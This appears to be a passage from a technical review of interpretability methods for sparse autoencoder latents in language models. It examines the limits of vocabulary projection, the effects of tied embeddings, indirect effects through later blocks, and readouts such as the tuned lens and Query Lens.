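To test whether tied embeddings cause the early peak, researchers could train two models with the same architecture, data and random seed, tying the embeddings in only one. They would then train SAEs on every layer of both models with the same method and run the same coherence tests. If tying is the cause, the early peak should appear only in the tied model, and projecting the untied model's decoder vectors through its embedding matrix should bring the peak back.

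OLMo-1B already offers a close approximation, with a tied version released in February 2024 and an untied one released that July. Lopardo and colleagues note that the two share the same core architecture but were trained on different versions of the dataset. Training SAEs with the same setup on both would take much less compute than training new language models, and it would remove the difference in SAE family.

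Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices may change what the early layers compute as well as how their latents look in the projection, which would complicate a comparison between tied and untied models. Lopardo and colleagues found that predictions read from the tied model's first layers were further from its final output than in the untied model, even with a correction learned for each layer. Projecting the untied model's latents through both matrices would show whether single-token latents are missing or are present but don't show up in the usual projection.

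### The first layer of GPT-2

The most striking agreement between the tokens that activate a latent and the tokens it promotes appears at the start of GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million latents in six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. They took the 20 tokens that activate each latent most, and counted the latent if its strongest activation was well above the second strongest, at least 12 of the 20 tokens were one word or its variants, and the top token was a complete word.

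GPT-2 had 364 single-token latents, of which 331 (91%) were in layer 0, 17 were in layer 1, and 16 were in the other ten layers. The top token in the vocabulary projection was also the top activating token for 89% of single-token latents, compared with 12% of other latents.

Cho and colleagues take this as confirmation that the latents identify particular words. That is a reasonable conclusion about the latents' input, but the match is very weak evidence about their output, because the layer 0 SAE sits at the residual stream before the first block, according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page. At that point, the vector contains only the token's embedding and a vector for its position.

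The layer 0 SAE therefore reconstructs embeddings. A latent for one word will have a decoder vector close to that word's embedding, and the average cosine similarity for single-token latents was 0.67. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings as output rows, so the projection ranks that word first. If someone randomized the weights of every attention and MLP block in GPT-2 but left the embeddings and final norm alone, the SAE, its projections and the 89% match would not change. Because the match does not depend on the blocks, it cannot show how the model uses the latent.

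The concentration in layer 0 did not appear in Gemma 2 2B, where no layer had more than 6% of the single-token latents. But the two models' figures are hard to compare because Cho and colleagues identified GPT-2's latents from their activations and Gemma's from their decoder vectors. The Gemma method accepts at most 1% of the latents in each layer, so the method itself largely produces the fairly even spread. "Layer 0" also means something different in Gemma Scope, whose residual-stream SAEs read the stream after each block, not before it.

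### How the directions change with depth

GPT-2's first block changes the residual stream so much that few layer 0 latents have a counterpart in layer 1. Cho and colleagues found no close match in layer 1 for 86.8% of them, even with a lenient cosine similarity cutoff of 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, the share without a match was only 16.0%. In Gemma 2 2B, the share was 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second, and below 5% in later layers.

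They also compared whole layers. For each layer, they found the 50 directions that account for most of the variation among its decoder vectors, then measured how well the spaces these directions span line up in neighbouring layers. A score of 1 means the two spaces are identical. GPT-2 scored 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and averaged more than 0.9 after that. Two unrelated 50-dimensional spaces in GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream would score about 0.2, so the main directions before and after the first block have little in common. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.23 between its first two layers but averaged only about 0.5 after that, so its main directions continue to change in later layers.

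Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the residual vectors of neighbouring layers in Pythia models are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. They trained one SAE on all layers at once, expecting a latent that became active at a token to stay active in later layers. For any one token, though, latents were often active at only a single layer. Small changes between neighbouring layers can also add up. The projection applies the unembedding directly to an early latent's direction, but later layers may change that direction many times before the model applies the unembedding.

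Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the residual vector grows longer with depth. The contribution of an early latent is therefore a smaller part of the residual stream by the final norm, which weakens the latent's direct effect even when its list of top tokens is accurate.

Early layers may also hold little information about the model's final prediction. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) decoded predictions from whole residual vectors at every layer using the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer's coordinates. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with 33% at the final layer. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions and nearly all of the early predictions of rarer tokens.

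The pattern was similar in GPT-2 XL, which has tied embeddings, and in two Llama models. A readout trained to match the final output predicts common tokens when a vector contains little information about what comes next. This suggests that using the wrong matrix or coordinates is only part of the reason early lists are incoherent. Many early latents probably hold information about the context that later blocks have yet to turn into a prediction. But the experiment applied the readout to whole vectors, so it does not rule out that individual early latents promote specific tokens.

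### How early latents affect the output

Cho and colleagues ablated single-token latents in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the logit of each latent's own token, averaged over every position where the latent was active. They compared this change with the effect of ablating other latents with similar activations. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 layers tested, counting each combination of model and SAE family separately.

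For these tests, Cho and colleagues chose latents whose decoder vectors point at one token's embedding. Because Gemma ties its embeddings, nearly all of these latents should have that token at or near the top of their projections. With Gemma Scope, the average change in the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers was −0.020, which lowers the token's odds by 2%. In the last quarter it was −0.262, which lowers them by 23%. The top-token lists for early and late latents would look equally convincing, but the early latents barely affect the token they seem to promote.

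Removing latents in the first quarter of layers disrupted later layers more than removing those in the last quarter. The total change in later layers' logit-lens readings was about seven times greater with Gemma Scope and 16 times greater with another SAE type, BatchTopK. Much of this difference may arise because an early latent in a 26-layer model has seven to nine times as many later layers to disrupt as a late one, so the Gemma Scope result may not mean that early latents disrupt each later layer more.

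These averages are also much smaller than the effects that Liu and Deng reported. In Gemma 2 9B, Cho and colleagues found an average change of −0.012 at layer 5 and −0.40 at layer 40, compared with Liu and Deng's medians of 1.36 and 7.1. The studies tested different latents, and using only the strongest text should enlarge the effect at any depth. But the gap is much larger at layer 5 (more than a hundredfold) than at layer 40 (about eighteenfold). One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that early latents raise their token's logit in some contexts and lower it in others. These effects would cancel in Cho and colleagues' signed average but not in Liu and Deng's absolute changes.

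The rise with depth does not occur in every model. In Llama, the average change was largest at layer 1, where ablation cut the token's odds by 84%, and shrank to about 10% by layer 30. If Llama's input and output vectors are as unrelated as those in OLMo and Pythia, most of the effect at layer 1 must pass through later blocks. The projection would then miss an important role of these latents, whereas in early Gemma layers it suggests a role that the latents hardly have.

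The choice of SAE also matters within a single model. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing each SAE family's latent for the token "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. At layer 1, the average drop was 0.152 for SAEs that allow 25 latents to be active at once and 0.036 for those that allow 100, perhaps because the effect is spread across more latents.

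Cho and colleagues also conclude that Llama Scope's latents are more redundant than Gemma Scope's. After an ablation, the token's rank in the same layer's logit lens stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of Llama Scope latents, but only 62% to 71% of Gemma Scope latents in the Gemma 2 models. But no model in the study had SAEs from both collections. In an early layer of an untied model, the logit lens may barely reflect the current token, so removing a latent for that token would change its rank little even if no other latent could replace it. Tied embeddings could therefore also explain part of the apparent difference between the SAE families.

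### Signs that an early reading should be set aside

No single layer number works as a cutoff, because the pattern depends on the model and the SAE. Several checks are more informative.

- The SAE reads the stream before the first block. Neuronpedia lists the location as the "hook point". In a tied model, a match at this location says almost nothing about the output.
- The model has tied embeddings, and the top tokens are forms of the word on which the latent is active. The list is then best treated as a description of the input, unless those tokens also tend to come next.
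- The model has separate matrices, and the embedding matrix gives a clearer list than the unembedding. The latent probably records an input token, and the unembedding list is likely to be noise.
- The list is no more coherent than those of random directions projected through the same matrix.
- Ablating the latent on a range of activating texts leaves the promoted tokens' logits almost unchanged, or raises them. The sign matters, and so does using texts other than the strongest one.

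These signs can apply to only some of the tokens in a list. For the layer 5 "concept" latent in GPT-2, the endings "ually" and "ual" are better evidence of an effect on the next token than " concept" is. Ablating the latent on texts containing "conceptually" would show whether the model relies on it to predict these endings.

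## Which effects of a latent does the projection leave out?

The vocabulary projection gives only a latent's direct effect on the logits. This is nearly the whole effect for a latent at the end of the model, but for any earlier latent, the projection leaves out the effects that pass through later blocks.

### One path out of many

If a latent adds a small vector δ to the residual vector x, the output f(x) of the next block changes as well, by approximately Jδ. Here J is the block's Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. After the block, the stream therefore differs by

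δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The next block acts on this difference in the same way. If n blocks follow the latent, one unit of activation changes the logits, to first order, by

U (I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁) d

Lee and colleagues derive this formula, leaving out the norms for brevity. With two later blocks, the product expands to

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

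Each term is a path from the latent to the unembedding. The I path passes through neither block. On the J₁ and J₂ paths, one block responds to the latent and its response goes directly to the unembedding. On the J₂J₁ path, the second block responds to the first block's response. The vocabulary projection, U d, keeps only the I term.

Each extra block doubles the number of paths. Three later layers with two blocks each give 2⁶ = 64 paths, and the projection keeps only the direct path, which skips every block. Six of the others pass through a single block, and 57 pass through two or more. After layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 13 layers remain, which gives about 67 million paths. These counts don't measure the size of the effects. The direct path can outweigh all the others if the blocks hardly respond to the latent, and the other paths' effects can partly cancel.

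The model's weights fix U and d, but J also depends on the text. A ReLU neuron passes on small changes in its input only in texts that turn it on, and an attention block's response depends on where its heads attend. Lee and colleagues measured how much the vector that reaches the end of Gemma 3 1B varies between contexts, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (no consistent part). The average was 0.89 for latents in layer 7, 0.71 in layer 13, 0.51 in layer 17 and 0.20 in layer 22.

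The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes. Ablation removes a latent's whole activation, which may switch neurons in later blocks on or off. The measured total effect can therefore differ from the formula's estimate even on the same text.

The projection can be far from the total effect. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the latent's decoder vector is (1, 0), and there is no final normalization. The unembedding row is (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. Adding the decoder vector to the residual stream causes one later block to add (−0.9, 2). The projection is 1 for A and 0 for B, but the total effect on the logits is 0.1 for A and 2 for B.

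| Part of the effect | Vector | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path (the projection) | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Later block's response | (−0.9, 2) | −0.9 | +2 |
| Total | (0.1, 2) | +0.1 | +2 |

The projection ranks A highest and shows no effect on B, although the latent mainly raises B. The score of +1 for A is still correct for the direct path. If the neurons that respond to this latent were inactive in another text, J would be zero and the projection would match the total effect exactly.

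Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer reads a latent only through a small set of directions, which they call a channel. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer in GPT-2 small, they fitted a linear map to predict the later layer's response from a latent's decoder vector, limiting each map to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Maps into the same later layer overlapped much more than maps into different ones. This result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because they compared the directions of the maps' outputs, not the directions the maps read. Two maps into layer 5 both predict what layer 5 writes, so their outputs could overlap even if the maps read quite different directions.

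### MLPs and attention heads that pass the information on

In the simplest kind of indirect effect, later blocks turn a representation of one word into a prediction of another. For example, the "primary" latent in Gemma 2 2B made the model write "school".

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) followed such steps on individual prompts. They approximated the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated other latents that promote each word's first letter in the correct position. Those letter latents activated latents that promote "DAG".

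When a model turns a word into a letter of an acronym, attention heads carry information from the word to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks there amplify it. The projection of a latent for "Digital" might well list forms of "digital" or words that follow it, but it would not show that the latent helps to produce the "D" of an acronym several words later.

The attention part of this route has a simple form. Suppose a head at a later position gives a share a of its attention to the position where the latent is active. If the attention stays fixed, and ignoring the norm, the head adds

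a W d

to the stream at the later position, where W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The matrix W can turn d towards quite different tokens. Even if it doesn't, the effect is on a prediction that the projection was not describing, because the token list covers only the position where the latent is active.

Many ablation experiments also leave out this route. Liu and Deng cut each text off at the token where the latent was most active and measured the logits for the next token, so their results exclude the latent's effects on later predictions.

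The acronym example describes the model only as far as the transcoder reproduces its behaviour. When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of a diverse set of prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added correction terms that made the outputs match exactly, although the steps in between could still differ. They tested the traced steps by changing latents in the original model, and the results mostly agreed. The full diagram for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Their pruning method cuts the number of latents and other nodes by about a factor of ten, while losing about 20% of the behaviour the diagram explains.

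### Latents that change where attention looks

A latent can also affect the output by changing which earlier positions a head attends to. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, so their diagrams leave out this effect. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have little influence, and they suspect it contributed mainly to the attention patterns.

Liu and Deng studied this route from the model's weights. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. It scores each key by its dot product with the query, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. A latent's decoder vector can contribute to either side. For latent i on the query side and latent j on the key side, the score is

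sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √h

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the two decoder vectors after multiplication by the head's query and key matrices, and h is the number of entries in each. This works much like a vocabulary projection, with other latents in place of tokens. Apart from the norm, the score between two positions in a real text is the sum of sᵢⱼ over all pairs of active latents, each multiplied by the two activations, plus terms for biases and the SAE's reconstruction error.

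Liu and Deng applied a softmax to each latent's scores across the whole dictionary for every head in the layer after the SAE. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other latents received over 95% of its attention. They called it a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten latents that attended to it most gave it over 25% of their attention on average. The table gives the average share of a layer's latents that qualified.

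| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares depend on the thresholds. Lowering the first from 95% to 50% raises the share of query specialists to 59.3% in Gemma 2 2B and 21.1% in Llama. The calculation also makes each latent compete with every other latent in the dictionary, whereas only a small fraction are active at once in a real text. Liu and Deng suggest that this may partly explain Llama's lower figures, since its SAEs have twice as many latents as Gemma's.

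To check the results on real text, they ablated up to 100 latents of each kind in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama. As in their tests of top tokens, they compared each latent with a matched control, this time a latent that did not qualify in any head. Removing a query specialist changed its head's attention more than removing the control did in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median ratio of the specialist's effect to the control's was at least 43 in every layer tested.

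The changes ranged from slight to substantial. For query specialists, the median KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was between 0.01 and 0.25. If a head had divided its attention equally between two tokens, a shift to 57% and 43% would give 0.01, and a shift to 81% and 19% would give 0.24. For key hubs, the average attention from later positions changed by a median of 0.0001 to 0.003, but this was still 9 to 37 times the effect of removing the control. Liu and Deng report the size of the hub changes but not their sign, so these medians don't show whether hubs attract or repel attention.

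These experiments are good evidence that individual latents influence attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng measured the change in attention but not the resulting change in the logits, so the experiments don't show how much of that influence reaches the output. They also tested each latent in the head where its score was highest and on the text that activated it most, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

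Latents with incoherent token lists may matter most for attention. In most layers of both Gemma models, latents that failed the coherence tests had higher average attention scores than those that passed, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In Llama's early layers, latents that clearly detect an input token sometimes had higher attention scores than the rest. An incoherent list is therefore poor evidence that a latent has no effect.

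### Erasure, compensation and the final norm

Later blocks can also remove what a latent writes. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao et al., 2023) reports attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently removed the output of an earlier head. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding, so it follows the same direct path as the vocabulary projection. It can therefore show a large effect on some tokens for the early head and a large opposite effect for the later heads, although these contributions mostly cancel.

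The −0.9 in the example with tokens A and B is this kind of erasure. Erasure also explains why an ablation can have less effect than the direct path predicts. If a block subtracts 0.9 for every unit that a latent writes, removing the latent also removes the subtraction, and A's logit falls by only 0.1. To first order, erasing a latent's output and compensating for its removal are the same response. But an ablation may also turn on previously inactive neurons, as in some accounts of the hydra effect, and the first-order formula does not include them. Later blocks' responses can't explain the small changes in rank that Cho and colleagues found after ablating Llama's latents, because they measured those ranks in the same layer, before any later block could respond.

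The final norm causes one more indirect effect, even for a latent in the last layer. The projection treats the norm's scale, r(x), as fixed, but the latent helps to determine it. If v is the vector that reaches the norm because of the latent, the first-order change in the output of an RMSNorm is

g ⊙ (v − (x̂ · v) x̂) / r(x)

where x̂ is the final residual vector scaled to length 1. The projection leaves out the second term in the brackets. If v points exactly along x, the two terms cancel. The latent could then have a long list of high scores without affecting the logits, because the norm removes any change that only lengthens the vector.

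A latent can also change the odds between two tokens when its projection score is zero for both. Suppose the final residual vector is (5, 1, 1) and every gain is 1. Token A's unembedding row is (1, 0, 0) and token B's is (0, 1, 0). A latent that adds (0, 0, 6) scores zero for both tokens because both rows have a zero in the third entry. But it raises the final norm's divisor from 3 to 5, which shrinks the gap between the two logits from 1.33 to 0.8 and lowers the odds of A over B from 3.8 to 2.2.

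The GPT-2 medium neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found to make the model less certain works this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found such neurons in a range of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so a list of promoted tokens cannot describe their role.

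### Latents that promote "Yes" without changing the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a clear example of direct scores identifying the wrong latents. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model sometimes reported an injection when there was one, and never when there wasn't.

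They looked for the cause among transcoder latents in later layers. For each latent with activation f, they computed

f × (u_Yes − u_No) · d

where u_Yes and u_No are the unembedding rows for the two answers. This is the latent's projection score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", multiplied by its activation. They then tested the 200 latents with the highest values and the 200 with the lowest.

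Their ablation returned each latent to its activation in a run without the injected vector, rather than setting it to zero. Ablating the 200 latents that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect on how often the model detected the injection. In the reverse test, copying those latents' activations from an injected run into an ordinary one produced almost no reports of an injection.

The latents that promoted "No" had a large effect. The paper calls them gates, because they are active by default and the injection lowers their activations. In a test with 100 concepts, returning the top-ranked gates to their usual activations cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activations from injected runs into ordinary runs made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

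The direct score was useful for finding the gates, and its sign matched their effect. For the "Yes" latents, it measured a push towards the word but didn't identify a cause of the answer. Several of these latents corresponded to interjections and other emphatic turns in informal text. The test doesn't show that their direct effect on "Yes" was zero, because if the injection doesn't change a latent's activation, returning it to its usual level has no effect, however strongly the latent promotes "Yes".

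In detection, the gates are suppressed by earlier latents that the paper calls evidence carriers. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is "granite". In six examples, removing all the carriers for the top-ranked gate roughly doubled its activation, although removing only the highest-ranked carriers had little effect on detection. The vocabulary projection of a latent for geological terms would not show that the latent helps to suppress a "No" elsewhere in the model.

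A first-order formula also could not capture how the top-ranked gate responds. The gate's activation is highest without an injection and falls when the researchers add either a concept vector or its opposite. In a linear approximation, reversing the added vector would reverse the change in activation, so if one vector lowered it, the other would raise it.

### How much a latent's effect varies between texts

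One corrected token list could describe a latent's total effect if later blocks always responded to the latent in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tests how consistent such effects are, using its own method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

For each text where a latent is active, the method runs the later part of the model twice. The first run starts from the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream, and the second from the same reconstruction without the latent. Subtracting the first set of logits from the second gives the effect of removing the latent in that text, including how later blocks and the final norm respond. Both runs use the reconstruction, so the SAE's errors do not count as part of the latent's effect.

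The method repeats this for up to 64 texts per latent and scales each vector of logit changes to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then checks whether the vectors all point the same way, lie along one line with either sign, form a few separate clusters, or vary within a space of a few dimensions. If they fit none of these patterns, the method tries a looser description, such as a diffuse spread, though some latents do not meet the criteria for that either.

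Hoang and colleagues chose two groups of latents from three SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has about 65,000 latents, and the three differ in how they keep most of their latents inactive.

Value-like latents are tied to stable information, such as which country a city is in. To find them, the researchers searched for a set of latents that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, would change the model's answer from France to Japan without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

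Pointer-like latents support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to arbitrary words, such as "find" for both "produce" and "smell", and the model had to give the right label when those words appeared among others. In other tasks, the model had to copy a word from a repeated sequence, apply rules about made-up categories or translate words. A latent counted as pointer-like for a task if it was active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right and met a similar test across different prompts.

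The table gives the share of latents in each effect class, leaving out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable texts.

| Directions of the effect | Value-like, ReLU SAE (7,715) | Value-like, TopK SAE (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka SAE (1,750) | Pointer-like, all three SAEs (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| One line with both signs, or separate clusters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
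| A few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No class fits | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

Very few latents in either group had effects that shared a single direction. Effects varied within a few dimensions for 19% of value-like latents across the three SAEs and 1.3% of pointer-like latents. The pointer-like total of 239 counts a latent once for each task in which it appears, and 57 of those counts come from the translation task, which Hoang and colleagues treat as a mixture of the two types.

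Pointer-like latents strongly affected the model's answers without promoting a fixed set of words. In the task with arbitrary labels, removing nine such latents from the TopK SAE together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

The way Hoang and colleagues chose the groups explains part of the contrast. A pointer-like latent had to be active on nearly all examples of a task in which the correct answer kept changing. Always promoting the same answer would not have helped much, so we would expect its effects to vary. The value-like group is also broad. In the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and probably not all of them represent countries. That may be why fewer of them had effects confined to a few dimensions.

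The totals are also hard to interpret because a large share of latents fall in no class. Hoang and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to those latents. Their results cover one layer of one model, and the class boundaries depend on chosen thresholds. The method compares raw logit changes, so it counts uniform shifts across all logits, which don't change the probabilities.

Even with these limits, any fixed token list has a problem, because a latent's effect rarely has the same direction across texts. In a text c, the first-order effect is U P(c) d, where P(c) is the product of the (I + J) factors for that text. The projection replaces P(c) with the identity matrix for every text. If P(c) d points towards "apple" in one text and "car" in another, no single ranking of the vocabulary can be right for both.

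Averaging a latent's effects over texts does not solve this. Suppose a copying latent adds 4 to the logit of the word to be copied, and that word is different in each of 100 texts. The latent multiplies the correct word's odds by about 55 every time, but its average effect on the logit of each of the 100 words is only 0.04, so a list of average effects would make an important latent look almost inactive.

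A fixed list can still be useful when a latent's effect varies. About 6% of the value-like latents had a clear average direction with smaller variations around it, and a single list could describe that average reasonably well. The projection can also be wrong when the effect is consistent. If the later block in the example with tokens A and B always responded in the same way, the latent would have one shared direction, but that direction would mainly raise B.

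### When the direct path is enough

The projection is best justified in late layers, where few blocks remain to change a latent's effect. Lee and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each of four layers of Gemma 3 1B and compared the projection's top 25 tokens with the 25 tokens that steering promoted most. The average overlap was 1.0% in layer 7, 3.8% in layer 13, 15.4% in layer 17 and 18.3% in layer 22.

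Three layers follow layer 22, so the projection keeps only one of the 64 paths from there to the output. Yet it agreed with steering better than a readout that estimated all 64 paths, whose overlap with steering was 15.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to variation between contexts. Close to the output, indirect effects are small, and estimating them adds more noise than information. The projection avoids this noise because its token ranking is the same in every text.

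An overlap of 18.3% is only four or five tokens out of 25. Steering on neutral prompts may also be a poor guide to what the latent does in ordinary text. The comparison supports the projection as the better of two imperfect readouts for these latents, but it doesn't show that the projected list is close to complete.

Ablations show a similar rise with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that ablating a latent changed the logit of its top projected token by a median of 1.2 at layer 16 and 4.6 at layer 30. The direct path becoming more important could explain this rise, but so could late latents having larger activations. A better test would compare each measured change with the direct effect that the projection predicts, given the latent's activation and the norm's scale in that text. If the two are close on a range of texts, later blocks add little to the latent's effect on that token.

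The overlap of 1.0% at layer 7 suggests that a latent's indirect effects usually do not cancel out when averaged over texts. If they did, the projection would match the average total effect even for a latent with many blocks after it, because the direct path is the only part of the effect that keeps the same direction in every text. Including the estimated indirect effects raised the overlap to 4.6%, so at least some of them must be consistent enough between texts to be worth measuring.

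## Can a readout include the effects that pass through later layers?

For a given text, increasing a latent's activation by one unit changes the logits by about U P d, where P combines the responses of all the later blocks. The vocabulary projection replaces P with the identity matrix. Researchers have tried three other replacements for P, and another option is to change the latent and run the model.

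| Readout | Token scores for decoder vector d | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | U d | None |
| Tuned lens | U(A d + b) | A matrix and a constant vector, trained for each layer |
| Jacobian lens | U P̄ d | P averaged over many texts, giving one matrix per layer |
| Query Lens | U P d | P on sampled reference texts, applied to one latent at a time |
| Ablation or TokenChange | Difference in logits between two runs | The model itself |

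### Why the tuned lens does not help with latents

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 as an improvement on the logit lens. For each layer, they trained a matrix A and a vector b to bring U(A h + b) as close as possible to the model's final prediction, where h is the whole residual vector.

Lee and colleagues applied tuned lenses to SAE latents in four models. On whole vectors, the lenses' output had a KL divergence from the final prediction that was 42% to 76% lower than the logit lens's, but in all four models the lenses gave slightly worse token lists than the plain projection when applied to decoder vectors.

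Lee and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The map is trained on whole residual vectors, which are sums of many active latents. A decoder vector is a single component with a different length and structure, so the map may not work on it.

The constant b is a second problem because it adds the same token scores to every latent's list, much like the bias in GPT-2's final norm. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens found that, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the layers, where A was close to the identity matrix. If the same is true of smaller models, the tuned lens can add little except b to the plain projection of an early latent.

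The training goal is also wrong for this purpose, because a tuned lens learns which predictions usually accompany a vector, whether or not the vector causes them. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens listed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, well before the other lenses did. If a map trained this way were applied to a latent, it could list tokens that tend to follow in the same texts but that the latent does not promote.

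### How Query Lens works

Query Lens replaces the learned map with the model's first-order response. The decoder-side version, which returns the tokens that a latent promotes, has four steps.

1. Run the model on reference text and record the activations at every block. Lee and colleagues used 1,024 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile.
2. Start with the latent's decoder vector, d, as a running vector u.
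3. At each later block, calculate how the block's output would respond to a tiny addition of u, and add that response to u. In symbols, u becomes u + Ju.
4. After the last block, multiply u by the unembedding and sort the tokens by score.

Step 3 includes every path through the later blocks without listing them. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients during training, finds each response in a single pass without storing a Jacobian.

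The choice of reference texts can change the list. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the direct path added 1 to A's score, and a later block added −0.9 to A's score and 2 to B's in texts where its neurons were active. If those neurons are active in half the reference texts, the average scores are 0.55 for A and 1 for B, so B comes first. If they are active in a fifth of the texts, the averages are 0.82 for A and 0.4 for B, so A comes first.

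The encoder-side version works backwards to find the tokens that activate the latent. It starts with the encoder vector and goes back through the earlier blocks to the input. The result is a vector g, the direction in which a small change to the current token's embedding would raise the latent's activation fastest. A real input can only change from one whole token to another, so the method scores each possible replacement t for the current token x by

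g · (eₜ − eₓ) / |eₜ − eₓ|

where eₜ and eₓ are the two tokens' embeddings. Dividing by the length of the difference prevents tokens with long embeddings from dominating the list. Most SAEs set weak activations to exactly zero, and a latent that is off therefore has a gradient of zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the value that the encoder computes before the threshold.

### How much Query Lens improves the token lists

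Lee and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of GPT-2 small and from four layers each of Gemma 3 270M, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They gave each model 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and steered it with each latent at two strengths. For each latent they recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. A readout's output score is the percentage of those 25 tokens that are also in its own top 25.

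| Model | Vocabulary projection | Tuned lens | TokenChange, latent set to 1 | TokenChange, latent set to 10 | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.57 | 12.03 | 13.61 | 12.68 | 15.24 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.13 | 5.38 | 5.87 | 9.74 | 10.63 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.84 | 7.81 | 6.45 | 8.37 | 9.26 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.31 | 8.14 | 8.13 | 8.89 | 9.36 |

Query Lens scored highest in every model, but its gains over the plain projection were modest. In GPT-2 small it found 3.8 of the 25 tokens on average, compared with 3.1 for the projection. In Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B it found about a third of a token more, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With lists of five tokens, the projection was slightly ahead in Qwen.

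Query Lens also consistently beat the projection in five further tests with other SAE widths and a larger model, and in three with transcoders. The largest gain was on a transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, where the score rose from 1.32% with the projection to 6.93% with Query Lens, although TokenChange reached 7.48%.

Every readout still misses most of the steered tokens. The linear approximation cannot be the only reason, because TokenChange runs the complete model and matched at most 14% of the tokens in the table. TokenChange and the steering test both measure total effects, but they use different texts and activation levels, and they agree on only a few of the top 25 tokens.

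The way the test ranks tokens probably lowers the scores too. It measures the change in a token's rank as a share of the vocabulary. In GPT-2, a token that rises from 100th place to 1st gains 0.2 percentage points, while one that rises from 40,000th to 20,000th gains 40. The 25 tokens counted as most promoted may therefore have been very unlikely before steering and still be unlikely afterwards. The same test is used for all the readouts, so comparing them is still informative, but a low score does not show that a readout misses the words the model goes on to write.

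### The gain depends on depth

The advantage of Query Lens is largest in layers far from the output, where the projection is weakest. Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler version on an SAE with about 16,000 latents per layer in Gemma 3 1B. This version includes only the direct path and the paths through exactly one later block.

| Layer | Vocabulary projection | One later block at most | Full Query Lens |
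|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

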